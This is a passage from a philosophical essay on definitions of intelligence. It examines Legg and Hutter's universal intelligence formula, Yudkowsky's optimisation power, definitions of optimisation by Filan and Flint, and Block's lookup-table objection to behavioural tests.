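Legg and Hutter reply that a definition isn't a test, and they compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity of any kind, though nobody can check for every kind. If randomness meant passing a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the ideal definition and look for better tests.

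This is a good reply, and the score can be approximated up to a point. Any program that describes an environment sets an upper limit on the environment's complexity, and so a lower limit on its weight. Testing an agent in many environments could therefore give a lower limit on its true score. But we couldn't tell exactly how far the true score was above that limit, so we often wouldn't know which of two agents scored higher.

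A practical test has to change the formula. Legg and Hutter mention the option of replacing *K* with Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps then has a value of 20 + 10 = 30 bits. Because longer running times raise this value, the search for the program with the lowest value can stop. Hernández-Orallo's test uses a version of this measure, but the test-taker only makes predictions, which don't affect what comes next. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) changes more, replacing the infinite sum with a finite list of tasks and chosen weights. This makes the score easy to calculate, but it brings back the question of which tasks to include, a question the formula was supposed to settle.

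### Unlimited time to think

Several definitions that Legg and Hutter collected require an intelligent system to manage with limited time or computing power. Legg and Hutter call this requirement "superfluous, or wrong". They argue that if limits are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention them. They also argue that it would be odd to call machines unintelligent because they were built with a newly discovered, vastly more powerful kind of computer. They add that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

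The rat is a good argument against dividing performance by resources, but it doesn't show that the formula can ignore resources. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment waits for the agent's action. An agent that took a century over each move would score the same as one that made the same moves in a second each, although only the fast one would be any use in a real emergency. The formula therefore doesn't already include the limits that reality imposes. Letting the environment carry on while the agent thinks would add them. Delay would then count only where it did harm, and the rat would get no credit for having a small brain.

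### First responses and learning in one total

In an environment with ten rounds, each worth up to 0.1, one agent might earn an average of 0.06 in every round. Another might earn nothing for four rounds while it works out what to do, then earn 0.1 in each of the remaining six. Both total 0.6, so the formula gives them the same score here. If the first round is new to both, the first-response schema gives them 60% and 0%.

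For Legg and Hutter, intelligence is adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows, so they would not want to rank the steady agent higher. They write that dealing with a difficult problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". Solving it only in the very long run may not take much intelligence either, since trial and error might be enough.

They are right that experience often explains immediate success, but it doesn't always explain it fully, as the case of the hunter-gatherer and the thorny tree shows.

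Their formula also doesn't follow their own view. An agent with the right answers built in collects reward from the first round, so it scores higher than one that has to learn them. If immediate success comes from experience, the formula counts that experience as intelligence. Chollet addresses this problem directly by dividing by prior knowledge.

Genewein and colleagues argue that because AIXI is a method of learning, it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training method, scored over a whole lifetime of learning. They would compare AIXI with a finished model only after giving AIXI the same training data. This removes unequal experience from the comparison, but we still can't tell from a single lifetime total how much of the reward came from good first responses and how much from later learning. Reporting the rewards round by round would show the difference, but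 it would produce a list, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single number.

### Why the definition is behavioural

In the formula, an agent is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of observations, rewards and actions. Two programs that give the same probabilities are therefore the same agent, however differently they work inside. The length of an environment's program determines that environment's weight, but the calculation doesn't use the agent's own program.

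Legg and Hutter had two reasons for defining machine intelligence by behaviour alone, even though anyone with access to a machine's code can read it. They wanted a single scale for everything from a fly to a robot, and nobody can read a fly's code. Their agent could even be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. They also wanted to build powerful and flexible machines, and for that purpose "what matters is *how well something works*". Understanding, creativity and consciousness count only if they affect performance. R. R. Gudwin, whose definition they quote, disagreed and wanted to examine a system's architecture as well.

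Legg and Hutter accept the consequences of their definition, including that a gigantic lookup table with a high score would be highly intelligent. Leike and Hutter later showed how such a table could score highly. It would store AIXI's first actions for every history the agent might meet. After that, the agent could do anything, because the remaining rewards would barely affect its score.

The definition also penalises a lack of motivation more than Block's notion of a capacity does. A child who is bored by a puzzle earns little reward and gets a low score, even if she could have solved it. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent in some abstract sense without pursuing any goal, but they think such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That seems too hasty in the child's case, since she might solve the puzzle tomorrow for a different reward.

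An agent's code can still be evidence of its intelligence. Legg and Hutter rank an agent that looks two steps back above one that looks back only one. They infer this from how the agents work, without running them in every environment. The agent with the longer memory can pick up every regularity that the other can, and more.

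## Intelligence as optimisation power

In Legg and Hutter's formula, the environment supplies the reward. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky instead proposed measuring how likely chance would have been to produce an outcome at least as good as the one that occurred. Yudkowsky (2008) introduced the idea in *Optimization* and developed it a few weeks later in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

He wanted to discuss AI that could help or harm humanity on a global scale without first settling whether a machine can really be intelligent. He argued that if a machine wiped out humanity, calling it merely mechanical would not lessen the harm.

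### Counting outcomes

To apply the measure, rank every possible outcome by some preference. Count the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and divide by the number of all outcomes. The optimisation power, in bits, is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share:

optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all outcomes)

With 1,024 equally weighted outcomes, it works out like this:

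| Outcome reached | Share at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1/1,024 | 10 bits |
| 32nd best | 32/1,024 = 1/32 | 5 bits |
| 512th best | 512/1,024 = 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Worst | 1,024/1,024 = 1 | 0 bits |

Each extra bit of optimisation power halves the size of the target a system can hit, so a system with 20 bits can hit a target that makes up about one in a million of the possible outcomes. Real achievements may need far more. One of Yudkowsky's examples is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Very few arrangements of those atoms would make a car of any kind, so the Corolla is highly optimised, even though faster and safer cars are possible.

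Yudkowsky links the measure to prediction, and finds it useful to call a process "optimising" when knowing its goals helps more in predicting what will happen than knowing its inner workings. Someone who plays chess against Deep Blue can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. To predict where billiard balls will stop, however, one normally has to work out every collision.

Optimisation power takes into account the order of the outcomes but not how far apart they are. If the possible prizes are $0, $9 and $10, winning $9 scores about 0.58 bits, the same as winning $1 when the prizes are $0, $1 and $10. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) tried a version that includes the distances, but that version depends on how bad the worst listed outcome is, even if that outcome could never happen.

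### How ten bits become eleven

If someone adds 1,024 worthless outcomes to the list, the best outcome becomes one of 2,048, and reaching it scores 11 bits instead of 10, though the system has done nothing different. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* complained that the figure seemed to depend more on the size of the problem than on anything else.

The usual reply is to weight outcomes by their default probability, meaning how likely they would be without optimisation. Yudkowsky allowed for such weights, and *Towards Measures of Optimisation* builds them into the definition, so that a system's power depends on the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one it achieved. If the worthless outcomes have a combined default probability of 1%, and the original 1,024 share the rest equally, reaching the best outcome counts as about 10.01 bits of optimisation. If the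 worthless outcomes can't happen, it counts as exactly 10.

This fixes the example, but someone now has to choose the default probabilities. A reader of the 2023 review imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Both are equally easy to press, yet pressing the first seems to score vastly more bits. It scores only one bit if the default is a random press of one of the two buttons, because the best world then has a probability of one half, but it scores an enormous number if the default is a world without the buttons. The reader also pointed out that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and thought that finding the right default was basically the entire problem.

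Even with an agreed default, the measure doesn't account for how hard the search was. If the goal is to reach the highest of 1,024 points in a landscape with one smooth hill, a climber can get there by always stepping upwards. If the landscape has many hills, the same method will probably leave her on a lower one. Reaching the highest point scores 10 bits in both landscapes. Yudkowsky answered an objection of this kind by saying that difficulty depends on who is searching, since a problem that is easy for one mind may be too hard for another. He is right, but the bits still measure only what a system achieved, and most people would want a measure of intelligence to give a higher score for reaching the highest point in the landscape with many hills.

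### Dividing by resources

Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which requires more than optimisation power measured in bits. The system also has to optimise in many domains and use few resources in doing so. To account for efficiency, he suggested dividing optimisation power by the resources used. He had once heard a senior AI researcher propose measuring a system's intelligence by its memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth. Yudkowsky thought that using more of these resources should lower the measure instead of raising it.

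Suppose one system achieves 10 bits of optimisation with 1,000 units of computation, and another achieves 8 bits with 10 units. The first gets 0.01 bits per unit and the second gets 0.8, so the second scores 80 times higher even though its result is worse.

That ranking makes sense if checking one outcome takes one unit. With 1,000 units, a system could check 1,000 of the 1,024 outcomes and find the best one about 98% of the time, without any insight. A result of 8 bits means finding one of the top four outcomes. Ten random checks would include one of those only about 4% of the time, so the second system must be using a better method than random checking.

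But the division misleads us if we take it literally. A device that uses one unit to pick a single outcome at random averages about 1.4 bits per unit, which puts it above both systems. Doubling the number of random checks adds only about one bit, so the same method looks less intelligent the longer it runs.

The economist Robin Hanson also thought that dividing by resources made little sense. He preferred a production function, which describes how a system's output changes with each input. A simple step in that direction is to compare systems on equal budgets. With ten units each, random checking averages about 4 bits and the second system gets 8. The second system's performance on ten units doesn't show how it would compare with the first on 1,000.

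In a discussion under *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong argued that the original measure already accounts for the computation a system uses, since a system that spends all its time calculating won't achieve much. His argument holds when the world changes while the system computes, but not for a puzzle that stays the same however long the system takes.

### Ten billion dollars

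Hanson also objected that people can achieve unlikely goals through wealth and power. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* gives the example of Bill Gates handing someone ten billion dollars. She can now achieve her goals in a much wider range of environments, so she does better by the wording of Legg and Hutter's definition, but few people would say she has become more intelligent. The essay concludes that we should divide by resources.

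Literal division is misleading here too. Suppose she could achieve 10 bits with $1,000 and 30 bits by spending the whole ten billion. Her score would fall from 0.01 bits per dollar to 0.000000003, which would imply that the gift had made her about three million times less intelligent. A more sensible approach is to compare her result with what other people would achieve with ten billion dollars.

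The computer scientist John McCarthy's definition deals with money more directly. He called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", a definition that the AI researcher Richard Sutton has adopted, for example in an interview with AIhub. Money and muscles help people achieve goals but don't compute, so the definition excludes them without any division. To apply it, though, we must identify which part of a system does the computing, and that is harder when someone spends their money on computers.

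A 2026 proposal from online discussion of AI defines intelligence as adaptive control of energy through information. It separates intrinsic intelligence (how well a system steers whatever energy it has) from effective intelligence (how much energy it can steer in practice). A bomb releases more energy in a second than a mathematician uses in a week, but doesn't steer it. By this definition, the ten billion dollars raise only the woman's effective intelligence, which seems right, and she isn't penalised for spending the money. But the proposal has no unit for quality of control, so it can't replace the measure in bits.

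The same proposal adds that an intelligent system preserves its future options. A squirrel that stores nuts gives up food now for a better chance of surviving the winter, whereas a fire burns whatever it can reach. The squirrel's behaviour can also score well on Yudkowsky's measure, but only if the preference ordering ranks outcomes partly by what they make possible later.

### Evolution and the thermostat

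Evolution does very well on optimisation power alone. Shaking a box of atoms would practically never produce a rabbit, so a rabbit represents a huge number of bits of optimisation. This arithmetic rules out random assembly, but not natural selection, which keeps helpful chance mutations and builds on them over billions of years. Similar arithmetic, which creationists use to argue for a designer, therefore doesn't show that one is needed.

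Evolution does badly on efficiency. Yudkowsky calls it stupid by human standards, even though nobody can yet build a butterfly, because engineers use vastly less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species. That verdict fits ordinary usage fairly well. He also denies that evolution is always optimising. One version of a gene may displace a second, which displaces a third, which displaces the first. A population that goes through this cycle isn't moving up any consistent ranking.

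By contrast, a thermostat has little optimisation power but is efficient. Suppose that without it a room would be equally likely to be at any of 32 temperatures, and the thermostat keeps it at the one its owner wants. It then exerts 5 bits of optimisation power, using a few pennies' worth of parts and hardly any computation. On efficiency alone, it might well rank above its owner, who could get the same result by watching a thermometer and adjusting the heating all day.

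The breadth requirement keeps the thermostat at the bottom. *Playing Taboo with "Intelligence"* illustrates breadth with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job, while a human can learn from both. But Yudkowsky doesn't give a rule for dividing the world into domains or for combining the bits from different ones, so a thermostat that works in a thousand different buildings could count as working in one domain or a thousand. Under Legg and Hutter's weights, despite their faults, a question like this has a definite answer.

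### Whose preference?

The measure requires assigning the system a preference, and a careless observer can always find one that makes the system look powerful. Any particular sequence of 30 fair coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so if an observer says the coin preferred the sequence it produced, the coin scores 30 bits. *Defining optimization* notes that anyone could describe any system this way, as optimising for exactly what it did.

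Yudkowsky replies that a preference must save more bits than it takes to describe. Sending someone the results of the 30 flips directly takes 30 bits. Describing a preference for that exact sequence also takes about 30, so you save nothing. Now suppose that every second flip came up heads. If it takes 10 bits to say that the coin prefers heads on every second flip, you save 15 bits on those flips, for a net saving of 5. If the pattern continues for another 30 flips, you save 15 more, whereas a preference for one exact sequence doesn't help you describe the next 30 flips.

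Hanson thought that without a narrow set of plausible preferences we might explain any behaviour as optimisation, but he found it interesting that this seldom causes trouble in practice. Yudkowsky attributed this to the things we call optimisers usually keeping the same preferences for longer than we need to observe them. For example, a chess player who wants to win this game will also want to win the next one.

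Saving bits isn't quite enough. If a coin always lands heads, saying so is just as informative as saying that it wants to land heads, and doesn't mention wanting. Yudkowsky therefore also requires that there be no better description that avoids goals. The thermostat arguably fails this condition, since "the heating comes on below 20°C" covers nearly everything it does.

The better description of a system can depend on who is describing it. Sutton accepts this in *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence* (2020), which treats having a goal as a matter of the stance an observer takes towards a system. Someone who uses a thermostat sees it as trying to keep the room warm, while an electrician repairing it might find it more useful to think about switches and wires. Andy Matuschak, in his notes *Rich Sutton – The Definition of Intelligence*, traces the idea to Daniel Dennett. Yudkowsky goes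 just as far, saying that a sufficiently powerful mind might predict people as we predict the moving parts of a machine, without needing to mention their goals.

Sutton's view doesn't have the odd implication that people become less intelligent whenever someone understands them better, because choosing a goal and measuring success at it are separate steps. Once two observers agree to judge a thermostat by how close it keeps the room to 20°C, they can measure its success with a thermometer. The ranking depends on the goal they chose, as it does in the first-response schema, but not on how well either of them understands the wiring.

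The number of bits also isn't the probability that something is optimising. Chance produces a 10-bit result only once in 1,024 attempts, yet such a result can be evidence against an optimiser. As one reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out, this is the case if we know that any optimiser present would achieve at least 100 bits.

### Bottle caps and livers

Many definitions of optimisation compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. On a simple version, a system optimises for something to the extent that there is more of it than there would be if the system were absent or acted randomly. Daniel Filan gives two counterexamples in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (2018), crediting the first to Abram Demski.

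Without a cap, the water in a bottle would evaporate or spill, so by the simple definition the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. Filan thinks the cap is just a rigid object, made by someone who wanted the water to stay there. He concedes that Yudkowsky's definition doesn't count the cap as an optimiser, since "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions goals. But he is uneasy about this reasoning, because a clumsy search program might also be easy to predict from its code, and he would still want to call it an optimiser.

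His second example is his own liver. It seems wrong to say that his liver is optimising his bank balance, even though the balance is far higher than it would be without a liver, since he would be dead and earning nothing. The liver is also too complicated for a short physical description, and it is hard to imagine anything else it could do that would make him much richer.

One reader answered by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on until someone twists it, but this one would stay on in a much wider range of circumstances, including when people tried hard to remove it. The reader suggested that this wider range distinguishes an optimiser.

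Alex Flint makes a similar idea precise in *The ground of optimization* (2020). He defines an optimising system as a physical process in which some part of the world moves predictably from any of a broad set of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, despite disturbances along the way. He treats whatever does the optimising and the thing it acts on as one system. A thermostat, heater and room qualify together, because the temperature returns to 20°C after someone opens a window. A capped bottle doesn't seem to qualify, because spilled water doesn't go back in. The liver may help to restore blood chemistry after a heavy meal, but it doesn't restore a bank balance after a bad investment.

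Flint's account handles Filan's cases well, but it also counts a marble in a bowl as an optimising system, because the marble rolls to the bottom from wherever it starts and returns there after a nudge. *Defining optimization* discusses such simple systems as "boring" optimisation. This is not a serious problem for a definition of optimisation, but it means that being an optimising system is far from sufficient for intelligence.

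Comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise can also miss real optimisers, as Filan argues in a later essay, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a robot tidies a room while a second robot waits nearby, ready to do the job if the first doesn't. The first robot makes no difference to the outcome, because the room would end up tidy either way, but it still does the tidying and has to work out where everything goes. If the default includes the second robot, Yudkowsky's measure gives the first one zero bits.

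Filan concludes that a definition of optimisation should refer to the algorithm inside the system. He counts gradient ascent as optimisation because he can see from its steps that it repeatedly makes small changes that each improve a score. He wants such a definition so that people could check a program for optimisation before running it. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system", and that as far as he knew nobody had yet found the definition he wanted.

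### Who gets the credit

A reader of *Optimization* remarked that with a workshop, the internet and a junkyard he might build a motor vehicle, but on a desert island he could build only a litter or perhaps a wooden bicycle. The vehicle represents many more bits of optimisation, even though he would be the same person in both places. Much of the credit for it seems to belong to the people who made the tools and worked out how engines run.

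Yudkowsky accepted the point and said it was one reason he wrote of "optimization processes" instead of optimisers. A nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science to produce, as well as a crew of builders. That is a reasonable point about power stations, but it doesn't tell us how intelligent one builder is. To judge that, we can keep the surroundings fixed and change the person. If two people have the same junkyard and only one builds something that runs, the junkyard can't explain the difference. The comparison applies only to that junkyard, and the other person might do better on the island.

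The same question arises about Deep Blue and its programmers. Bits from independent tasks add up, so if Deep Blue scores 10 bits in each game, it has 1,000 after a hundred games, although the programmers did their work only once. Yudkowsky observes that people tend to be impressed by the writing of the program and give no further credit for each win, even though the program has to find good moves afresh in every game. He concludes that impressiveness to humans is a more complicated notion than optimisation power, because it depends on how humans approach a problem. Chollet, who thinks the intelligence was in the programmers' work, would presumably agree with people who give credit only for writing the program.

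### Success by trial and error

A box has 1,024 buttons, one of which opens it. A device that presses them in turn needs about 512 presses on average. A woman who has never seen such a box works out the right button from a diagram on the lid and presses it first. Both open the box, so both score 10 bits of optimisation power, although only the woman's first response was effective.

Yudkowsky's refinement separates them if failed presses count as a resource. She gets 10 bits per press and the device gets about 0.02. But this penalises the device for the resources its failures use, not for having no idea what to do, and sometimes failures use very little. An electronic device might try every button in a thousandth of a second, while she studies the diagram for a minute. The device is then more efficient if time is the resource counted. Similarly, when bacteria meet a new antibiotic, nearly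 all of them may die, but if a few happen to be resistant, their descendants can replace the population within days. The population ends up well suited to the drug without any bacterium needing to respond well to anything new.

Measuring efficiency also doesn't distinguish the woman from a man whom the maker had told which button to press, since he too opens the box at the first attempt, and faster. Yudkowsky suggested an alternative that could distinguish them, based on how much prior optimisation a result required. The maker's tip supplied all 10 of the man's bits, whereas the woman found hers by reading an unfamiliar diagram. The reasoning is close to Chollet's for dividing by prior knowledge, and it brings novelty into a definition that doesn't explicitly include it.

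Novelty also seems to explain why intelligence is thought to require breadth. In the example of the bee and the beaver, a human watches them, thinks "Oh, I see how to do it", and builds a dam with a honeycomb structure for extra strength. She looks clever because she had never built a dam before. The example is supposed to illustrate success in more than one domain, but a big enough lookup table could manage that too, although the storage required would be absurdly large.

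## Behavioural definitions and the lookup-table objection

A lookup table large enough to succeed in many domains would also be large enough to hold a conversation. In 1981 Block used such a table to argue that no behaviour, and no capacity for behaviour, is enough to make a system intelligent. He started with Turing's test as a definition of intelligence and fixed several of its flaws before arguing against it.

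### From passing a test to having a capacity

Turing probably did not intend to define intelligence. Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Turing treated passing the test as sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, Turing said that whether a machine could pass was not the same question as whether machines think, but was near enough for his purposes. But people also use "Turing test" to refer to purely behavioural conditions that allegedly guarantee intelligence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes.

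The crudest behavioural definition equates intelligence with passing the test, which means the test can never be wrong. Block first repairs this by defining intelligence as a disposition to pass, so a lucky pass no longer counts.

This version still depends on the judge. A perceptive judge may fail an intelligent machine for its machine-like style, and a gullible one may pass a program with no intelligence. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranks "father" above "everybody", so it responds to "My father is afraid of everybody" with a question about what else comes to mind when the user thinks of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

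Block thinks it is silly to let the nature of intelligence depend on how gullible people are. Asking the judge whether the candidate is intelligent, instead of whether it is human, would not help, because the definition would then contain the word being defined.

Block therefore removes the judge from the definition. He supposes, as an "enormous concession" to behaviourists, that someone can define a "sensible" reply without mentioning intelligence. Intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, is then a disposition to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. This definition covers every remark anyone might make, so it no longer relies on a judge to think of good questions.

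Philosophers had three standard objections to behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is just having certain dispositions to behave. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach argued that behaviour depends on several mental states at once. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone in front of her only if she believes it is ice cream, and not axle grease offered as a joke. Hilary Putnam imagined perfect actors, who feel pain but never show it. The third objection is that a paralysed person can be in pain without any disposition to wince or cry out.

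All three objections show that an intelligent system may have no disposition to reply sensibly. In his last revision of the definition, Block therefore replaces the disposition with a capacity, which people who are paralysed or feigning stupidity still have.

The standard objections show that intelligence doesn't require a disposition to reply sensibly, but they don't show that the capacity to do so is insufficient for intelligence. Although a perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any, it is hard to see how anyone could perfectly fake intelligence without being intelligent. Block designed his machine to show that something could have the capacity to reply sensibly and still not be intelligent.

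### Two recent behavioural accounts

Recent behavioural accounts cover more than conversation. Coelho Mollo calls a system intelligent if its behaviour has four marks often enough:

- It is general, meaning appropriate in a variety of circumstances.
- It is flexible, changing appropriately when circumstances are new, changed or uncertain.
- It is goal-directed, in that it suits goals the system plausibly has.
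- It is adaptive, changing appropriately in light of the system's earlier dealings with the world.

He chose these marks because they recur in definitions from several fields. The words "often enough" exclude lucky successes, and generality excludes a program that can only recognise objects in pictures. Flexibility covers much of what the first-response schema measures, and adaptivity covers the learning that the schema leaves out.

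In *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023) want a definition of intelligence that can be applied like black-box testing in software engineering, where the tester sees only a program's inputs and outputs. Under such a definition, nobody could deny that a machine is intelligent just because it doesn't think the way people do.

Their formula is a weighted combination of several quantities. One is how closely the system's internal model matches the real world. Another is how close the system's chosen actions bring that model to its goal, divided by the time it took to choose them. The rest measure how much the model, the planning and the speed improve with experience. The formula includes time because a system with accurate knowledge and unlimited time could find the best plan by brute force.

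Sritriratanarak and Garcia deny that a lookup table has to be intelligent, saying that a table covering every possible input to a task gives perfect skill at that task without any other intelligence. But it is hard to see how a black-box tester could reach this conclusion. If she infers the internal model from the outputs, a table will seem to have the same model as any system that gives the same outputs, and it may well answer faster. If she opens the machine to find the model, she is no longer doing black-box testing. Sritriratanarak and Garcia acknowledge that they have not said how to measure the terms in their formula. Until they do, it seems that their definition either counts the table as intelligent or is not purely behavioural.

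### Block's machine

Block asks us to imagine programmers listing every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. The list is enormous but finite, because there are only so many keys and keystrokes in an hour. The programmers keep only the strings that read as conversations in which at least one party talks sensibly, though the other may talk nonsense. To make the sensible side convincing, they might imagine how one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would reply.

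The judge then types a sentence, A. The machine finds all the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way until the hour is over.

Each reply therefore depends on the whole conversation so far. In an example of McDermott's, the judge says that it is sunny, and the machine replies that the forecast was for rain. When the judge admits to lying, the machine says that it must have passed the first part of the test. This reply comes next in a string that begins with the three earlier sentences, and the machine produces it without working out that the judge was checking whether it could see outside.

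Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. This avoids storing the same opening many times, but Block thinks it makes the machine no more intelligent.

Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had made a similar point in 1956. They observed that a machine with a large enough table of replies could pass Turing's test, and thought that a definition of thinking should involve "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses". According to McDermott, Block was the first to analyse the argument thoroughly.

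In Block's view the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". His argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. A machine that takes every reply from a stored list of sensible conversations is possible.
2. It would have the capacity to reply sensibly to anything a judge might type.
3. It would not be intelligent.
4. Therefore, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
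5. An intelligent being could be exactly like the machine in everything it does and could do.
6. Therefore, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

The last line is psychologism. Block admits that he has not quite shown that the machine could match a real person exactly, but replies that the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out what she would say.

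The last premise also does not entail psychologism. If two systems behave alike and only one is intelligent, something other than behaviour must make the difference. That could be their processing or their history, such as who thought of the replies.

Block extends the argument from conversation to everything a person does. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain pictures made of black and white dots. A grid of 100 dots can show 2¹⁰⁰ pictures, or about 10³⁰, so the number of possible picture sequences in any fixed time is finite. In principle, programmers could list them all and store a movement for each, which would give a robot every behavioural capacity that people have. McDermott finds this much harder to conceive than a typed conversation, because the programmers would have to anticipate everything that could physically happen near the robot, including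 a jet flying overhead or someone challenging it to table tennis.

### Can the machine reply to anything?

The machine's replies must have plausible timing as well as the right words. A person will usually take longer to work out 40,803 ÷ 203 than 347 + 702, so McDermott adds a delay to each stored reply. He also has to stop the judges from comparing conversations, because two judges who typed the same things would get identical replies if the tree stored only one at each point.

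A lookup table written last year could not contain sensible views on this morning's news. Block answers that an intelligent person might not know the news either, and that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has heard no news for 25 years.

The time limit is a more serious problem, because the machine has no stored replies left when the hour is over, whereas a person could go on talking. Block replies that a longer test needs only a longer list, and that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a Turing test that lasted 500 years.

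A behaviourist could reply that people stop because they die, get bored or run out of memory, and that without these obstacles they could perhaps go on for ever, while a finite list must end. Block concedes that people probably have an unlimited capacity in this idealised sense. But he argues that describing this capacity requires separating the mechanisms that process language from those for memory, motivation and emotion, and a behaviourist cannot define intelligence by referring to mental mechanisms.

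This answers the behaviourist, but it also shows how much the example depends on a fixed range of inputs. Like the table adder, Block's machine works only within the range its makers planned for, and this limit matters especially for a definition based on novelty.

### Could such a machine exist?

Suppose the judge knows only 1,000 words and every remark she types is 20 words long. She then has 1,000²⁰ = 10⁶⁰ possible remarks. The machine's second reply depends on her first two remarks, and there are 10¹²⁰ such pairs. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A machine that stored one reply on every atom would have room for only one in 10⁴⁰ of the second replies it needs.

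Most of those remarks are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves too many possible conversations for the machine to store. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he guesses that 10¹⁵ of these make sense. Six such remarks from the judge could form 10⁹⁰ different sequences. For an hour's conversation of 100 sentences, Block gets 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

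McDermott lets the judge type up to 500 characters at a time, using the 10,000 most common words, punctuation and some invented names. He estimates that this allows about 10³⁶⁷ different inputs. For 50 exchanges he puts the total at about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, although 10³⁶⁷ raised to the 50th power is 10¹⁸³⁵⁰. A lookup table with either number of entries would be far too large to fit in the universe.

To make a version of the machine more feasible, Block suggests holding the conversation in Basic English, which has only 850 words. But 850²⁰ is still about 4 × 10⁵⁸, so the machine would again run out of atoms on the second turn. He also suggests imitating an ordinary person, who gets bored, misreads questions and rambles, by combining a smaller set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's.

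McDermott objects that a program with such tricks may no longer be a trivial lookup table. Suppose the judge says his name is Pradeep and half an hour later asks the program to recall it. An exhaustive table needs separate branches for Pradeep, Michio, Fred and every other name. A program that stores and retrieves the name needs only one set of branches. It is smaller because it does something the table doesn't. McDermott says nobody has shown how to shrink the table substantially without doing serious research on language and knowledge.

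*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2015), summarises an argument based only on the laws of physics. Shieber calculated how much information a region of space-time can hold and how fast information can travel, and concluded that a machine with memorised answers could pass a Turing test of at most a few seconds. He does not consider a test that short to be a Turing test.

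Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. If someone defined a square as a figure with four equal sides, a rhombus with no right angles would refute the definition even if nobody could draw one. In the same way, if intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly, then nothing could have that capacity without being intelligent, even in an imaginary case. Block adds that some region of the universe might contain infinitely divisible matter, in which case the whole list could fit inside a head.

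He also considers whether the definition states a law of human psychology. He answers that the machine would break laws of physics, not psychology. If gravity followed a different law, for example, people's minds might still work just as they do now.

Block's reply seems right about definitions, while Shieber's argument concerns evidence. If Shieber is right, a real machine that passes an hour-long test can't be drawing its replies from a list of whole conversations, so we can ignore that possibility when judging it. That would defend Turing if, as Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue, he claimed only that a machine that does well in the test thinks in the actual world. It wouldn't defend the claim that intelligence consists in the capacity to reply sensibly.

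### Adding a limit on resources

Daniel Dennett suggested changing the definition to exclude Block's lookup table. On his version, a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly while avoiding an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources required. This excludes the table because its size multiplies with each turn of the conversation.

Block replies that accepting this amendment means accepting psychologism, because it puts a condition on internal processing. He also finds the amendment ambiguous. If the system only has to postpone the combinatorial explosion long enough to get through the test, the table might still qualify in a world with enough storage. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might not qualify, since human thinking may also rely on methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks.

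A simple limit on size, though, would not concede quite as much as Block says, because an engineer could measure a machine's volume and power supply without knowing anything about its procedure. David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed a similar requirement, that a program passing the test should also be reasonably small. A definition with such a limit is not purely behavioural, but like Yudkowsky's division by resources, it doesn't specify what kind of processing an intelligent system must use.

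Block also doubts that limiting resources would exclude every unintelligent system. He imagines a computer that calculates the movements of all the particles in someone's body and uses the result to type exactly what she would type. It solves the same equations repeatedly, so its task need not grow exponentially. He thinks the computer would be calculating particle movements and not thinking about the conversation. But he calls this only arguable and admits that his case is incomplete, so the example adds little to the lookup-table one.

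### Whose intelligence is it?

When the machine makes a clever pun, it is repeating one that a programmer thought of and put in the list. Block concludes that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. In the same way, the brilliance of the memorised philosophical remarks belongs to the people who wrote them.

According to Block, this argument doesn't apply to every machine that people build, because programmers could give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems. The solutions it found would then be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even if we owe it to our parents. McDermott similarly notes that a game-playing program can play much better than the person who wrote it and find a forced win that she could never have seen.

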